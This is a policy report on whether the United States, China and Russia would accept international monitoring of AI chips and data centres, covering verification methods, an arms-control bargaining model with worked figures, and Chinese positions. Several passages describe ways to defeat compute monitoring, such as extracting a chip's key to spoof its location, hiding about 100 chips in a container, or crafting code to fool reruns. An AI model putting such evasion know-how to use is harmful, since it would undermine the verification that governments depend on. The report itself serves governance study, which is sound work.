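# Would the United States, China and Russia accept monitoring of their AI computing power? What published assessments say

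## What would a state be accepting, and who has tried to judge whether it would?

Compute monitoring is any arrangement in which one state, or an international body, checks where another state's AI chips are or what they are used for. AI chips are specialised processors that companies install by the thousand in data centres, where they supply the computing power, or "compute", to train and run AI models.

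The idea of monitoring computing power comes mostly from researchers who think governments may one day want to limit advanced AI by treaty, but doubt that those governments would trust each other to comply. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted one such treaty at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group which argues that building powerful AI under current conditions would most likely kill everyone. Their treaty would put a coalition led by the United States and China in charge of halting dangerous advances in AI. Because the parties don't trust each other, it relies heavily on verification, which means checking whether each party is following the rules. A milder proposal came in July 2026, when more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according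 to a report by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington. Russia has a much smaller role in AI, and is included largely because of its long history of nuclear inspections with the United States.

As of December 2026, the United States and China hold official talks on AI and have agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. They have not announced any monitoring of chips or data centres. Neither Xinhua's account of the November summit in Shenzhen, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), nor US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's remarks afterwards, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), mentions any.

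An AI model needs data, algorithms and compute. Monitoring focuses on compute because data and algorithms are information, which anyone can copy, while chips are physical objects and so easier to control, as Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verification for International AI Governance*. Chips also come from very few places. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report in *How to Catch a GPU* that the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that goes with them, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the lithography machines that the most advanced factories need. In principle, someone could count every new AI chip in the world by watching a handful of sites.

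Monitoring could get harder because algorithms keep improving. If the compute needed for a given ability falls, monitors will have to worry about smaller and smaller facilities.

### From satellites to source code

How much a government gives up depends on the kind of monitoring the other side wants. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten methods by whether they need cooperation from nobody, from the suspected state, or from the chip makers. A finer division has seven levels, ordered roughly from least to most intrusive.

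The least intrusive form of monitoring is observation from outside. Arms controllers call a state's own satellites and intelligence services its "national technical means", and using them requires no permission. Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts, or around 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, with cooling equipment as the main giveaway. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second. If a training run gets 40% of that, a fairly typical share, 10,000 of them would need about a month to do the 10^25 operations that Wasil and colleagues give for the most powerful models of 2024. A rival using satellites can therefore learn where the big sites are and roughly how big, but could still miss one able to train a 2024 frontier model, and would learn almost nothing about what the chips are doing. The research group Epoch AI, working from public sources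 and looking only for large sites, located the facilities holding 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips.

Next are declarations, in which a government lists how many chips it has, their types and their addresses. In the scheme Koopmanschap and Barten describe, most existing chips would enter the monitoring system this way when a state joins. A rival would learn from the list the national total, and therefore the size of any lead, as well as the location of every declared site, which would interest military planners. The list could also be false. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the UN's scientific advisers, warns that self-reporting by AI developers is no substitute for outside checks, and self-reporting by governments seems unlikely to be any better.

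On the third rung, the chips report where they are. MIRI's *Summary* of its verification research describes the usual method, in which the chip exchanges signals with several servers and the delay gives its approximate position. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds came from at most 1,500 kilometres away. A cheat can add delay to make the chip look more distant, but can't make it look closer. However, a well-resourced cheat can extract the chip's secret key and have another machine answer in its place, and MIRI says current chips are not built to prevent this. A rival would learn which region the chips are in and whether they have moved.

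Much of the work on location checks is meant for a different purpose, enforcing American export controls. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) covers methods that exporters, auditors or the US government could put in place in about a year, and adds that these could also help monitor future international agreements. The technology might carry over, but when a Chinese company agrees to tracking as a condition of buying a chip, that doesn't mean its government has agreed to be monitored.

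The fourth rung is to put devices on a data centre's network cables or power lines. Chips training a large model swap enormous amounts of data with each other, so their traffic and power draw can differ from those of chips answering users' questions. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, the hardware firm Amodo describes a pilot that fitted a rack of Nvidia H200 chips with network taps, which copy the traffic on a cable. A rival could use such devices to see how busy a site is, and perhaps when a big training run starts and stops. MIRI notes that to read the patterns properly, inspectors would first need temporary access to samples of the site's normal work.

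Visiting inspectors, on the fifth rung, would count chips, look for tampering and perhaps install cameras. MIRI compares this to START, the nuclear arms treaty under which American and Russian inspectors visited each other's bases. The inspectors would see the hardware, the building's layout and its security arrangements. Permanent inspectors, one rung up, would see all of that every day, along with when new equipment arrives, what breaks and which weeks the site runs at full capacity. Seven of the eight proposals for AI agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include on-site inspectors of some sort. The treaty by Scher and colleagues goes further. It includes continuing physical access to the chips at first, and hardware is switched off wherever the checks leave doubt.

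The highest level of monitoring is checking what a chip is actually computing. The data centre keeps logs of its work, and inspectors rerun a sample of it on hardware that both sides trust to see if the results match. Done crudely, this would expose the most valuable secrets: the code, the training data and the model's weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model. The people designing these systems are trying to avoid that. Amodo wants the two sides to define a narrow set of checkable claims and keep everything else hidden. In China, Dong argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that modern cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened while revealing nothing about weights or data. If that works in a real data centre when the other party is a hostile state, this level of monitoring might reveal less than a resident inspector would see.

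The openness that proves compliance may also make a state less secure, a problem Harack and colleagues call the transparency-security trade-off. It is most severe where the same chips serve an army or an intelligence agency. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes how the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, combines declared inventories, site visits, remote surveillance, environmental samples and satellite images. A serious AI agreement would probably combine methods in a similar way, and a government would have to accept all of them together.

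### Workable, acceptable, signed

Published judgements often mix three questions: whether the monitoring is technically workable, whether a government would consent to it on its own territory (which is what "acceptance" means here), and whether the governments will sign an agreement by a given date.

MIRI says in-person inspections could begin almost immediately with current technology, so counting chips at known sites is more or less technically feasible. But Wasil and colleagues warn that states may see on-site inspections as an intrusion on their sovereignty, and expect willingness to accept them to depend on factors such as how much the countries distrust each other and how worried they are about AI. Even two governments willing to admit inspectors might not sign an agreement for years because they were preoccupied with disputes over tariffs or Taiwan.

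States can also reach an agreement without accepting any monitoring. Bessent said after Shenzhen that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne reported. Neither country had to let anyone in to check. Rules on AI-enabled weapons are among the hardest to verify. Harack and colleagues expect only limited verification of them even after five years of serious effort, but think rules on data-centre computing would be verifiable by then. Joining talks doesn't amount to accepting monitoring either. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) describes plans for the official dialogue to share testing methods and create a direct alert channel, and a government can do both without letting foreigners inspect its chips.

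### Where the judgements come from

Four kinds of published work bear on whether states would accept monitoring, and they rest on very different evidence.

The largest body of work consists of technical studies with political assumptions built in. Researchers design a monitoring scheme and ask whether a determined cheat could beat it. Some, such as Koopmanschap and Barten, say they analyse only technical feasibility and leave out legal, commercial and sovereignty problems. Harack and colleagues account for politics by assuming the worst: that developers can spread training across many small data centres with little loss, that algorithms may improve quickly, that armies and spy agencies will use AI for secret work, and that future treaties might have to cover even that work. This is a sensible way to design a robust scheme, since one that survives all four assumptions should also survive easier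 conditions. A successful design would weaken the objection that monitoring must expose secrets, but it wouldn't show whether a defence ministry would believe the engineers or had other reasons to refuse. The MIRI treaty is even weaker evidence of whether states would accept monitoring, because it starts by assuming a coalition led by Washington and Beijing.

Country analyses start from the government instead, drawing on speeches, laws, past treaties and details of which officials control what. For instance, Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reported that the first round of the new AI dialogue took place inside the two countries' economic and trade consultations. An analyst might reasonably suspect that the officials there had no authority over military data centres. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*,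 an analysis of this type about the talks, warns that rivalry over hardware and military uses leaves any discussion of AI safety vulnerable to worries about intent, access and verification. Such analyses can identify who would have to agree to monitoring and what those people have objected to before. But as far as the public record shows, the governments have never had a concrete monitoring offer to consider. Refusing in a speech is easy, and the refusal may only be an opening position.

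Statements from unofficial dialogues are another source of evidence. Diplomats call talks between non-officials "Track II", official talks "Track 1", and mixtures of the two "Track 1.5". Joint research papers are similar to these statements. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 24 November 2026), for example, has twelve authors, including Chinese and Western experts. It shows that informed people on both sides can discuss verification in public and agree on a text. This is especially useful evidence about China, where outsiders see little of the internal debate. But its authors can't commit any government, and they say that finding mutually acceptable arrangements will take more research, testing and engagement with the public authorities. People who volunteer for this work are also probably keener on cooperation than the officials who would have to approve any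 arrangement.

Numerical forecasts are the most precise kind of judgement and the easiest to misread. A forecaster gives a probability for a tightly worded event, such as the United States and China signing an AI treaty with inspections by 2035, and the outcome eventually shows how good the forecast was, which is a cleaner test than the other kinds of judgement face. But the probability combines whether governments would accept inspectors with whether they would sign a treaty in time. Suppose the forecast is 5% (all the figures here are invented). There could be a 50% chance that both governments would accept inspectors and a 10% chance that, if willing, they would sign a treaty in time (0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05). Or there could be a 5% chance of acceptance and near certainty that willing governments would sign in time. A reader can't tell from the 5% alone which is the case, and so can't tell how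 likely Beijing or Washington is to tolerate monitoring. The question's wording matters too. If it asks only about "an agreement on AI", another declaration like the one in Shenzhen might count as a yes even if no country admitted inspectors.

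## Can better monitoring technology make acceptance more likely?

Most researchers who design monitoring schemes hope that better technology will make acceptance more likely. They reason that governments refuse inspections because inspectors see too much, so a device that proves compliance and reveals nothing else should remove that objection. A formal theory of arms control supports this reasoning to a surprising degree. But the theory rests on assumptions about weapons that may not hold for AI, and nobody has yet built such a device.

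### Why states refuse to be watched

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), by the political scientists Coe and Vaynman, examines why rivals rarely agree to stay militarily level at a lower cost, even though they would all be better off. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its militaries in 2016. Coe and Vaynman think that fear of secret cheating, the usual explanation, can't be the whole story, because a state can choose how secret to be. A state that wanted to prove it was complying could let inspectors go anywhere and look at anything, so they ask why states don't do this.

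Monitoring involves a transparency-security trade-off. An inspector who checks a military base for banned missiles also learns how to attack it. A deal therefore needs enough openness to deter cheating, but not so much that it endangers the inspected state.

Their model has two states, one that could arm and one that wants to watch it. In each period, the first state decides whether to open itself to monitoring and whether to invest secretly in arms, at a cost k. The investment succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, the watcher still has a probability τ of noticing the attempt, and opening up makes τ higher. A cheat that the watcher catches loses the benefits of the deal. Cheating doesn't pay as long as

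δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here S is what the two sides together save by avoiding an arms race or a war, which is the most the watcher can offer as a reward for good behaviour. G is how much better off the cheat would be if it succeeded than if the deal collapsed. The factor δ, slightly below 1, discounts the future. The left side is the reward the cheat can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. Raising τ increases the left side, so cheating stops being worthwhile at some minimum level of detection, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement.

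There is also a maximum, called the security requirement, on how much the watcher can be allowed to learn. The more it learns, the better it would do in a war or an arms race, and at some point it would gain more by exploiting its knowledge than by keeping the deal. The other state can foresee this, so it refuses to open up that far. A deal with inspections is possible only if the minimum is below the maximum. If satellites and spies already provide the minimum, neither state has to open up.

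In the version above, only one side can cheat, but Coe and Vaynman show in an appendix that the main results hold when both sides can arm, which is closer to the situation between the United States and China.

The model assumes that everyone finds out as soon as an investment succeeds, because a state gains bargaining power by showing off a new weapon. This fits AI badly, since a government that secretly trained a powerful AI system might prefer to use it quietly, for hacking or for further AI research. It would lose its reward only if the monitoring caught it, so the monitoring would have to be better than the formula suggests.

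### A worked example

The figures here are invented, and they describe a single decision instead of the repeated game in the full model.

Suppose satellites reveal nothing useful about how a country is using its chips. The country gains 60 points if it carries out a banned training run undetected and loses 40 if monitors catch it. If monitors catch violations with probability p, the expected gain from cheating is 60(1 − p) − 40p = 60 − 100p, which falls to zero when p reaches 60%.

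Suppose keeping the deal is worth 30 to the rival that does the monitoring. More thorough monitoring also leaks more secrets, so suppose those secrets are worth 40p to the rival, where p is the share of violations the system catches. The rival would do better by exploiting the secrets than by keeping the deal once 40p is more than 30, which happens when p is above 75%. A deal is therefore possible with any system that catches between 60% and 75% of violations, because that range satisfies both sides.

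If the same chips are at a site next to a military network, the leaks are worth 80p, and the rival is tempted once p passes 37.5%. The monitored country can't safely allow more than that, but the rival needs at least 60% to deter cheating. The two countries therefore reach no deal, although both would be better off with one.

Better technology can make a deal possible again. If engineers build a device that catches as many violations but leaks half as much, the leaks are again worth 40p and the maximum returns to 75%. But if better algorithms raise the gain from a successful secret run to 160, cheating is worthwhile until p reaches 80%, which is above that maximum, so no deal is possible.

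| Situation (illustrative figures) | Detection needed to deter cheating | Most the monitored state can safely allow | Room for a deal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian site | 60% | 75% | Yes |
| Site beside a military network | 60% | 37.5% | No |
| Same site, with a device that halves the leaks | 60% | 75% | Yes |
| Same device, but a secret run is worth more | 80% | 75% | No |

Better monitoring technology doesn't make acceptance more likely until it crosses a threshold. If the leaks had started at 160p, halving them would have raised the maximum from about 19% to 37.5%. That is still well short of 60%, so a big engineering improvement would have had no political effect.

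At the other extreme, monitoring would give the watcher no military advantage. Coe and Vaynman prove that a deal then always exists in their model, no matter how tempting it is to cheat. This result is strong theoretical support for work on confidential monitoring.

### Is AI the wrong kind of technology?

The gap between the two requirements may be impossible to close for some technologies. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) sort technologies by how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones, and by how widely armies and businesses use them. A battleship doesn't look like a cargo ship, but a military drone can look just like a commercial one, so inspectors need a closer look. If the technology is used everywhere, inspectors who come to see one thing will see many others. When a technology is widely used and its military and civilian uses are hard to tell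 apart, it falls into what Vaynman and Volpe call a "dead zone" for arms control.

One study classified 24 military technologies, some of which changed category over time, giving 29 cases. Five were in the "dead zone", where military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and the technology is so widely used that inspections could reveal much about a country's other forces. These were cyber weapons, modern drones, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953 and space technology since 1970. Only biotechnology got an arms control agreement, and that agreement has no formal verification system. Military and civilian uses of nuclear technology are also hard to tell apart, since the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. But nuclear technology has few uses and is kept separate from other activities, so an inspector at a reactor learns little about the rest of the country's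 forces.

Vaynman and Volpe conclude that attempts to control AI will face "insurmountable challenges". They argue that military AI will probably look like civilian AI from the outside, so telling the two apart would require opening up the system. They expect states to be unwilling to risk that because AI will be part of so many other things.

This conclusion is an extrapolation because AI isn't one of the 24 technologies in the study. The study excludes anything that is only a component of a weapon, such as a microprocessor, and anything that merely makes other weapons work better. It says most of the excluded technologies would have supported its theory, since no agreements limit them, but acknowledges that states had little to gain from limiting them.

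The conclusion is also about military applications of AI, and compute monitoring has a narrower target. If a treaty caps the size of training runs whatever their purpose, inspectors only need to know how big a run is, not whether it is military or civilian. Large data centres are also relatively few. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that between 335 and 1,325 worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, so in number they are more like nuclear reactors than drones.

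A rule that applies regardless of purpose has the drawback of also restricting civilian work. As an extreme example, Coe and Vaynman mention that between the world wars, the great powers could have made limits on mechanised armies easy to check by banning all motor vehicles, including civilian ones. A cap on training runs could be far less restrictive, depending on where negotiators set it.

Monitoring devices can only partly solve the problem of civilian and military users sharing sites and chips. Harack and colleagues suggest that governments avoid putting AI facilities near other sensitive equipment, such as advanced military hardware. In the worked example, this would move the chips from the second row of the table back to the first without any new technology. But governments have to do this while the data centres are being built, possibly years before anyone proposes a treaty.

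### What the technical studies found

The main studies broadly agree about whether monitoring is workable. Crude methods could start soon, while the discreet ones need years of work.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed breakdown of possible checks, based on a literature review and interviews with 18 experts. It considers rules for projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. A monitor has to establish that the declared work is what the country says it is, and that there is no undeclared work at known or hidden data centres. The paper describes six largely independent "layers" of checks, any of which might be enough on its own if fully built. Three are security features inside the chips, taps on the cables between chips, and sensors that measure things like power draw. The other three rely on people, through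 whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary spying.

Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every implementation problem they identified. But they expect that states could get around the chip and device layers until researchers make substantial progress on a long list of problems. The layers that rely on people need much less preparation, but their effectiveness depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. These layers would also require large concessions from a government, which would have to let foreigners question its engineers or protect citizens who inform on it.

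In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) similarly conclude that the vast majority of the approaches they reviewed need years of research before they can be used. They are still optimistic because physical access can often replace technology that isn't ready. For example, inspectors and cameras can keep track of chips until the chips can report their location securely.

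This is a good argument that monitoring is workable, but it does little to show that governments would be more likely to accept it. Inspectors and cameras may catch as many violations as a secure chip would, but they also reveal more unrelated information, so in the worked example the leaks go up while p stays the same. Governments therefore have the most reason to refuse the methods that are available soonest.

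One of Scher and Thiergart's proposals avoids some of this. Training needs much more traffic between chips than answering users' questions does, so inspectors could let a group of, say, 128 chips communicate quickly among themselves but restrict the group's connection to the outside. The group could still serve users, but it couldn't efficiently join a training run spread over many groups. Inspectors would have to visit the hardware and keep watch on it, but they wouldn't need to see any code. Scher and Thiergart think this is possible with minor changes to existing technology.

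Harack and colleagues, drawing on a literature review and informal conversations across several disciplines, explain why AI-enabled weapons are much harder to monitor than data centres. To show that software can't fire a weapon without a human, a state might have to reveal the weapon's design. Even then, it could load different software after the inspectors left. A data centre stays in one place, and monitors can watch it continuously.

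### How the limit affects the intrusion

How much access monitors need depends heavily on what the treaty forbids. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared specify a limit on computing. The strictest bans training runs above 10^24 operations, while the loosest allows runs up to 10^27, a thousand times more.

The strictest proposal, the MIRI treaty of November 2025, would monitor training runs above 10^22 operations and any group of more than 16 H100 chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, 100 H100s fit inside a 12-metre container with no unusual cooling equipment. Running at 40% of peak speed, they could do 10^24 operations in about 290 days. Satellites have almost no chance of finding such a container, which helps explain why the treaty includes surprise inspections, protection for whistleblowers and monitoring of where AI researchers work.

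With a limit of 10^27, a cheat would need 100,000 of the same chips to finish in the same 290 days. Koopmanschap and Barten think a site that size would be hard to hide, although they can't rule it out. Monitors would still need some access to know what the declared sites were doing, but they would have much less reason to search the rest of the country. However, the cheat could spread the work over many small sites, which would weaken this advantage.

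The limit probably has to fall as algorithms improve. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that, as it falls, finding hidden chips is the part of enforcement most likely to become impossible. They are more confident about tracking new chips and monitoring known ones. A treaty could therefore become more intrusive every few years even if every monitoring device worked perfectly.

### Checking a rival's work without seeing it

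The most ambitious designs are meant to let a country prove compliance without disclosing sensitive information. Harack and colleagues describe one based on a data centre that two countries build, inspect and guard together.

Suppose country A wants to show country B that a training run followed the rules. While A's chips work, security features in the chips or devices on the network cables produce a "commitment" to the data, a short string that works like a fingerprint. B can't learn anything about the data from it, but if A later swaps in different data, the fingerprint won't match. Afterwards, A sends the real code and training records, encrypted, to the shared data centre, and B sends its own secret tests. The computers there check A's data against the earlier fingerprint, run B's tests, and release only the result. B finds out whether A complied without seeing the model or revealing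 its tests to A.

Coe and Vaynman say that a third party could in principle remove the trade-off altogether, provided that both sides trust it and neither can infiltrate it. This is a serious condition, because the United States reportedly used the UN inspections in Iraq to gather intelligence. A shared data centre could act as the third party without leaking what it inspects, but both sides would have to trust whoever built it. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order".

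Much of the difficulty comes from physical access to the chips, which might let a country extract the other side's secrets or change how the system behaves. To prevent this, Harack and colleagues assume that both sides inspect all the hardware in every relevant data centre and then monitor it continuously. So although the confidential design protects the code and the model's weights, it still needs a lot of access, and a rival would learn whatever inspectors can see on a visit.

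Armies may be unwilling to reveal even where their chips are. Harack and colleagues suggest putting the chips in sealed, monitored containers that the army could move to undisclosed places. They also suggest delaying some checks so that any leaked information is out of date. However, a delay could let a violation go unnoticed for longer.

The monitoring equipment itself must also be checked. Nobody can examine the entire structure of a finished cutting-edge chip without destroying it, which is a problem given Chinese fears of hidden functions in American chips. This is a good reason to prefer separate devices on cables or around the chips, because they can use older, simpler components that the two countries make or examine together. Harack and colleagues think focused work might produce such devices in as little as several months, while a new feature inside AI chips would take years to spread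 through the world's data centres.

A shared data centre can run any test the two sides agree on, but researchers don't yet have reliable tests for many of the properties that a treaty might cover. According to Baker and colleagues, researchers also haven't solved the problem of detecting code and data that a cheater has designed to fool a partial rerun.

If an automated test gives an unclear answer, the countries may want a person to investigate, but that person would remember any secrets they saw. Harack and colleagues consider having human assessors see the secrets, give a yes-or-no answer, and then live in isolation, possibly for years. They concede that the extreme version of this seems unworkable in most cases.

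Above all, the shared data centre can only check work that somebody declares. It does nothing about the container with 100 chips in it.

### Does verifiable mean acceptable?

Better monitoring technology could plausibly decide whether two governments accept monitoring when both already want a limit and the main obstacle is concern about what inspectors might see. Otherwise, the case for this is much weaker.

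The proof that a deal always exists if monitoring gives away no advantage assumes that arming is a waste both sides would rather avoid. This is reasonable for missiles, which earn nothing, but a large training run can produce a commercial product or tools for scientists as well as a military advantage. A government that expects AI to pay for itself many times over may think it would lose from a limit even if its rival obeyed perfectly. In that case, there is no saving for the two sides to share, however discreet the monitoring is. A narrow rule covering only systems that both governments consider dangerous to themselves would suffer less from this problem than a broad cap.

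In the model, both sides also know accurately how much the monitoring reveals. Real governments have to guess, and a suspicious one will behave as if the device leaks secrets. Beliefs can change without new technology. In Coe and Vaynman's account of the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, a new sensor and narrower inspections eased American worries, but Soviet leaders agreed largely because they decided their own military was exaggerating the danger.

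A monitoring system that protects every secret could still be unacceptable if it includes a kill switch, because a rival might be able to turn off part of a country's economy. Half of the eight sets of proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, including the MIRI treaty, contain some form of remote kill switch for chips. Baker and colleagues recommend caution with monitoring tools that also serve as enforcement tools, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any action. That should help, but foreigners would still have a say in whether a country's computers run.

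Companies may object as well. Checking that a cutting-edge chip has no hidden functions would involve close scrutiny of the firms that design and make it, and Harack and colleagues expect those firms to guard their trade secrets fiercely. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that legal, commercial and sovereignty problems "may bind earlier than technical limits". Concerns about kill switches and trade secrets show how that could happen. But the warning is a caveat rather than a finding that these problems will stop monitoring before technical limits do, because Koopmanschap and Barten didn't systematically examine them or model how the United States and China would check each other.

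Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* says of arms control in general that both sides also have to be open to an agreement in principle before its enforcement becomes a serious question. Vaynman's more recent work, as summarised in New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026), argues that uncertainty after domestic upheavals such as a change of leader can make arms control possible. If so, an unexpected change of leader could do more to make AI monitoring acceptable than improvements in monitoring technology such as network taps.

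The technical studies can't show whether better monitoring technology would make acceptance more likely, because they assume political will or leave others to supply it. Scher and Thiergart assume substantial will, and Harack and colleagues say that their optimistic predictions depend on it. Baker and colleagues suggest that a shared danger, perhaps made obvious by a crisis, could push rivals to cooperate, but argue that even then they might do so only if they could verify compliance. Verification may therefore be necessary for a deal without being enough to bring one about. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues say that the will to adopt their treaty does not yet exist.

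The studies are also less independent than they appear. Aaron Scher worked on the MIRI treaty, the study with Thiergart and the Oxford study led by Harack. Miles Brundage worked on both the Oxford study and the one led by Baker. Koopmanschap and Barten took the basic structure of their analysis from the MIRI treaty. The studies' agreement on technical matters is still evidence, but weaker evidence than if several separate teams had reached the same conclusion.

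The strongest argument for better technology is that a government that rejects inspectors today might still accept a sealed device that reports only yes or no. Scher and Thiergart think that effective verification could be a catalyst for agreements, and the theory explains how that might happen. But developing the technology also depends on governments. Someone has to pay for the research and let outsiders attach prototypes to real data centres, and a government with no interest in a treaty has little reason to do either.

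Pilot projects are one way out of this circle. Baker and colleagues recommend them, along with "red teaming", in which experts try to defeat the equipment. A government could let a rival's engineers attack a monitoring device at one commercial data centre with nothing secret nearby, and it wouldn't have to commit to a treaty. If the device withstood the attack and the government still refused to allow it elsewhere, that would be fairly good evidence that fear of leaked secrets wasn't its real objection.

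## Would China accept it?

The Chinese government appears never to have said publicly whether it would let foreigners monitor its AI chips or data centres under a two-way agreement. Analysts have to infer its position from China's record on nuclear weapons, Chinese scholars' publications, and Chinese regulators' objections in 2025 to American chips that might report their location. The evidence is fairly strong that China would refuse monitoring that the United States designs and runs alone, but much weaker that it would refuse a scheme covering both countries equally.

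### The sceptical case

The most detailed sceptical argument is in Chris McGuire's *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, which the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, published just before the May 2026 summit in Beijing. McGuire led US policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under President Biden, and before that worked on arms control with Russia at the State Department.

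McGuire considers China extremely unlikely to accept a limit on its AI that stops it catching up with the United States. By McGuire's account, China is about eight months behind and thinks it can catch up, so it worries more about falling further behind than about terrorists getting a dangerous model. Beijing would see any limit on its AI as arms control, which leading Chinese military strategists describe as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages. Those strategists think Soviet concessions to Washington helped bring about the Soviet Union's decline. Chinese leaders also never went through anything like the Cuban Missile Crisis, which frightened Washington and Moscow into their first two nuclear agreements within nine months. Even if China accepted a limit, McGuire adds, nobody could verify the agreement and China probably wouldn't keep it.

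The best-supported claim is that Beijing distrusts arms control. Tong Zhao, a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment who was then working in Beijing, told Panda (2020), in *The United States, China, and the Future of Arms Control*, that China's geopolitical strategists mostly see arms control as a tool that stronger states use to undermine weaker ones. In The Economist's *MAD problem* (2026), which discusses AI, Zhao similarly says that Chinese strategists are generally sceptical of agreements with a technologically superior partner. The article traces some of this wariness to the "unequal treaties" that foreign powers imposed on China in the 19th century.

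In Foreign Affairs' *China and America Are Courting Nuclear Catastrophe* (2026), Zhao writes that Beijing has almost tripled its stock of nuclear warheads since 2019, by American estimates, while refusing arms control talks, meaningful transparency and even basic confidence-building measures. China won't reveal how many of its missiles carry nuclear warheads, so it seems unlikely to welcome foreign inspectors.

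But Zhao also thinks the offer matters. In 2020, Washington wanted China to join its talks with Russia but did not make clear what China would be signing. Zhao thought Beijing would respond better to concrete proposals in areas of shared interest, and that an ambitious deal would require the United States to negotiate over its own capabilities, starting with missile defence. Zhao's 2026 essay adds that Beijing has been more willing to consider proposals covering all five permanent members of the UN Security Council. China's distrust may therefore depend partly on who is asking and what they offer.

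China's nuclear secrecy may also be a poor guide to whether it would accept AI monitoring. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control* links this secrecy to China's defensive nuclear posture. A country with fewer warheads than its rival can protect them by hiding them. The same reasoning could apply to military computing, but commercial data centres are visible from space and have no deterrent role that depends on hiding them.

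China's record may also reflect a preference for a different kind of arms control. *China on Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Strategic Stability* (2019), a University of Maryland working paper, describes a historical Chinese preference for broad declarations, rules of behaviour and self-restraint, while the United States has preferred numerical limits and detailed verification. This explanation involves less hostility but may be worse for the prospects of compute monitoring, because a cap on training runs enforced by inspectors closely fits the American approach.

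McGuire's main evidence about AI itself is a single meeting, the official talks in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans sent technical experts, while the Chinese sent diplomats who complained about export controls on chips. The Economist's sources say the Chinese side refused to discuss AI safety until Washington lifted the controls. Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026) gives a milder explanation, that the two sides came expecting different conversations. None of these accounts mentions a proposal for monitoring, so the meeting is decent evidence of Beijing's priorities in 2024 but little evidence of whether it would accept inspectors.

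The Cuban Missile Crisis premise is weaker. China had its own nuclear scare in 1969, when Soviet officials hinted at attacking its nuclear sites during a border conflict. In 1996 it also signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which provides for on-site inspections, although it never ratified it. The writer Sebastian Mallaby had heard the same premise from friends in the Biden administration. He told The Wire China he was surprised when people at Chinese AI institutes and technology companies raised AI safety unprompted. Those people don't set military policy, so his account is only mild evidence against McGuire.

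McGuire's article gives no argument for its final step, that nobody could verify an agreement. This claim conflicts with the technical studies, which mostly found that inspectors could start counting chips at known sites with existing technology. It is also hard to reconcile with McGuire's remedy, which is for Washington to widen its lead by tightening export controls. McGuire predicts that China would then comply because it would "fear detection and reprisal", but China would have no detection to fear if an agreement were impossible to verify. Perhaps McGuire means that superior American AI would make verification possible later, but then the obstacle is partly technical and not just Chinese attitudes.

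Sceptics disagree about what Beijing wants. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, also assumes that China is behind, but concludes that China would benefit from slowing everyone else down while it tries to speed up. On this view Beijing might want an AI treaty, whereas McGuire expects it to avoid one. On either view, Beijing would resist effective monitoring, because a government that hoped to cheat would want weak checks. A Chinese offer to admit inspectors to its largest data centres would be strong evidence against both views.

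### What Chinese experts have endorsed

In November 2025 the Chinese government published its first white paper on arms control in 20 years. It was the first to devote a chapter to newer fields such as outer space, cyberspace and AI, according to Jiang (2026) in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*. But the Toda Peace Institute's *China’s Expanding Arms Control Agenda and East Asian Security* finds that the principles behind China's policy lack operational detail and verification commitments, which limits their immediate practical effect.

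Chinese officials and advisers have also talked about slowing AI down. The Economist reports that Chinese diplomats have floated a pause in AI development. At an event in the US Capitol in April 2026, Xue Lan, a government adviser, and Yi Zeng, the head of Beijing's AI safety institute, called for global efforts to regulate AI and even slow it. Ryan Fedasiuk, a former Biden official, told the magazine that such concerns are performative. Beijing risks little by supporting a pause as long as nobody asks how other countries would check that China had paused.

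Dong, an associate professor at Tsinghua University, comes closest to answering whether China would accept monitoring. In an August 2026 article, Dong argues that countries have been wrong to try to rebuild trust before they cooperate. Cold War rivals could cooperate without trust because they had seismic monitoring, satellites and on-site inspections. Dong wants similar verification for AI that is "continuous, independent and jointly designed".

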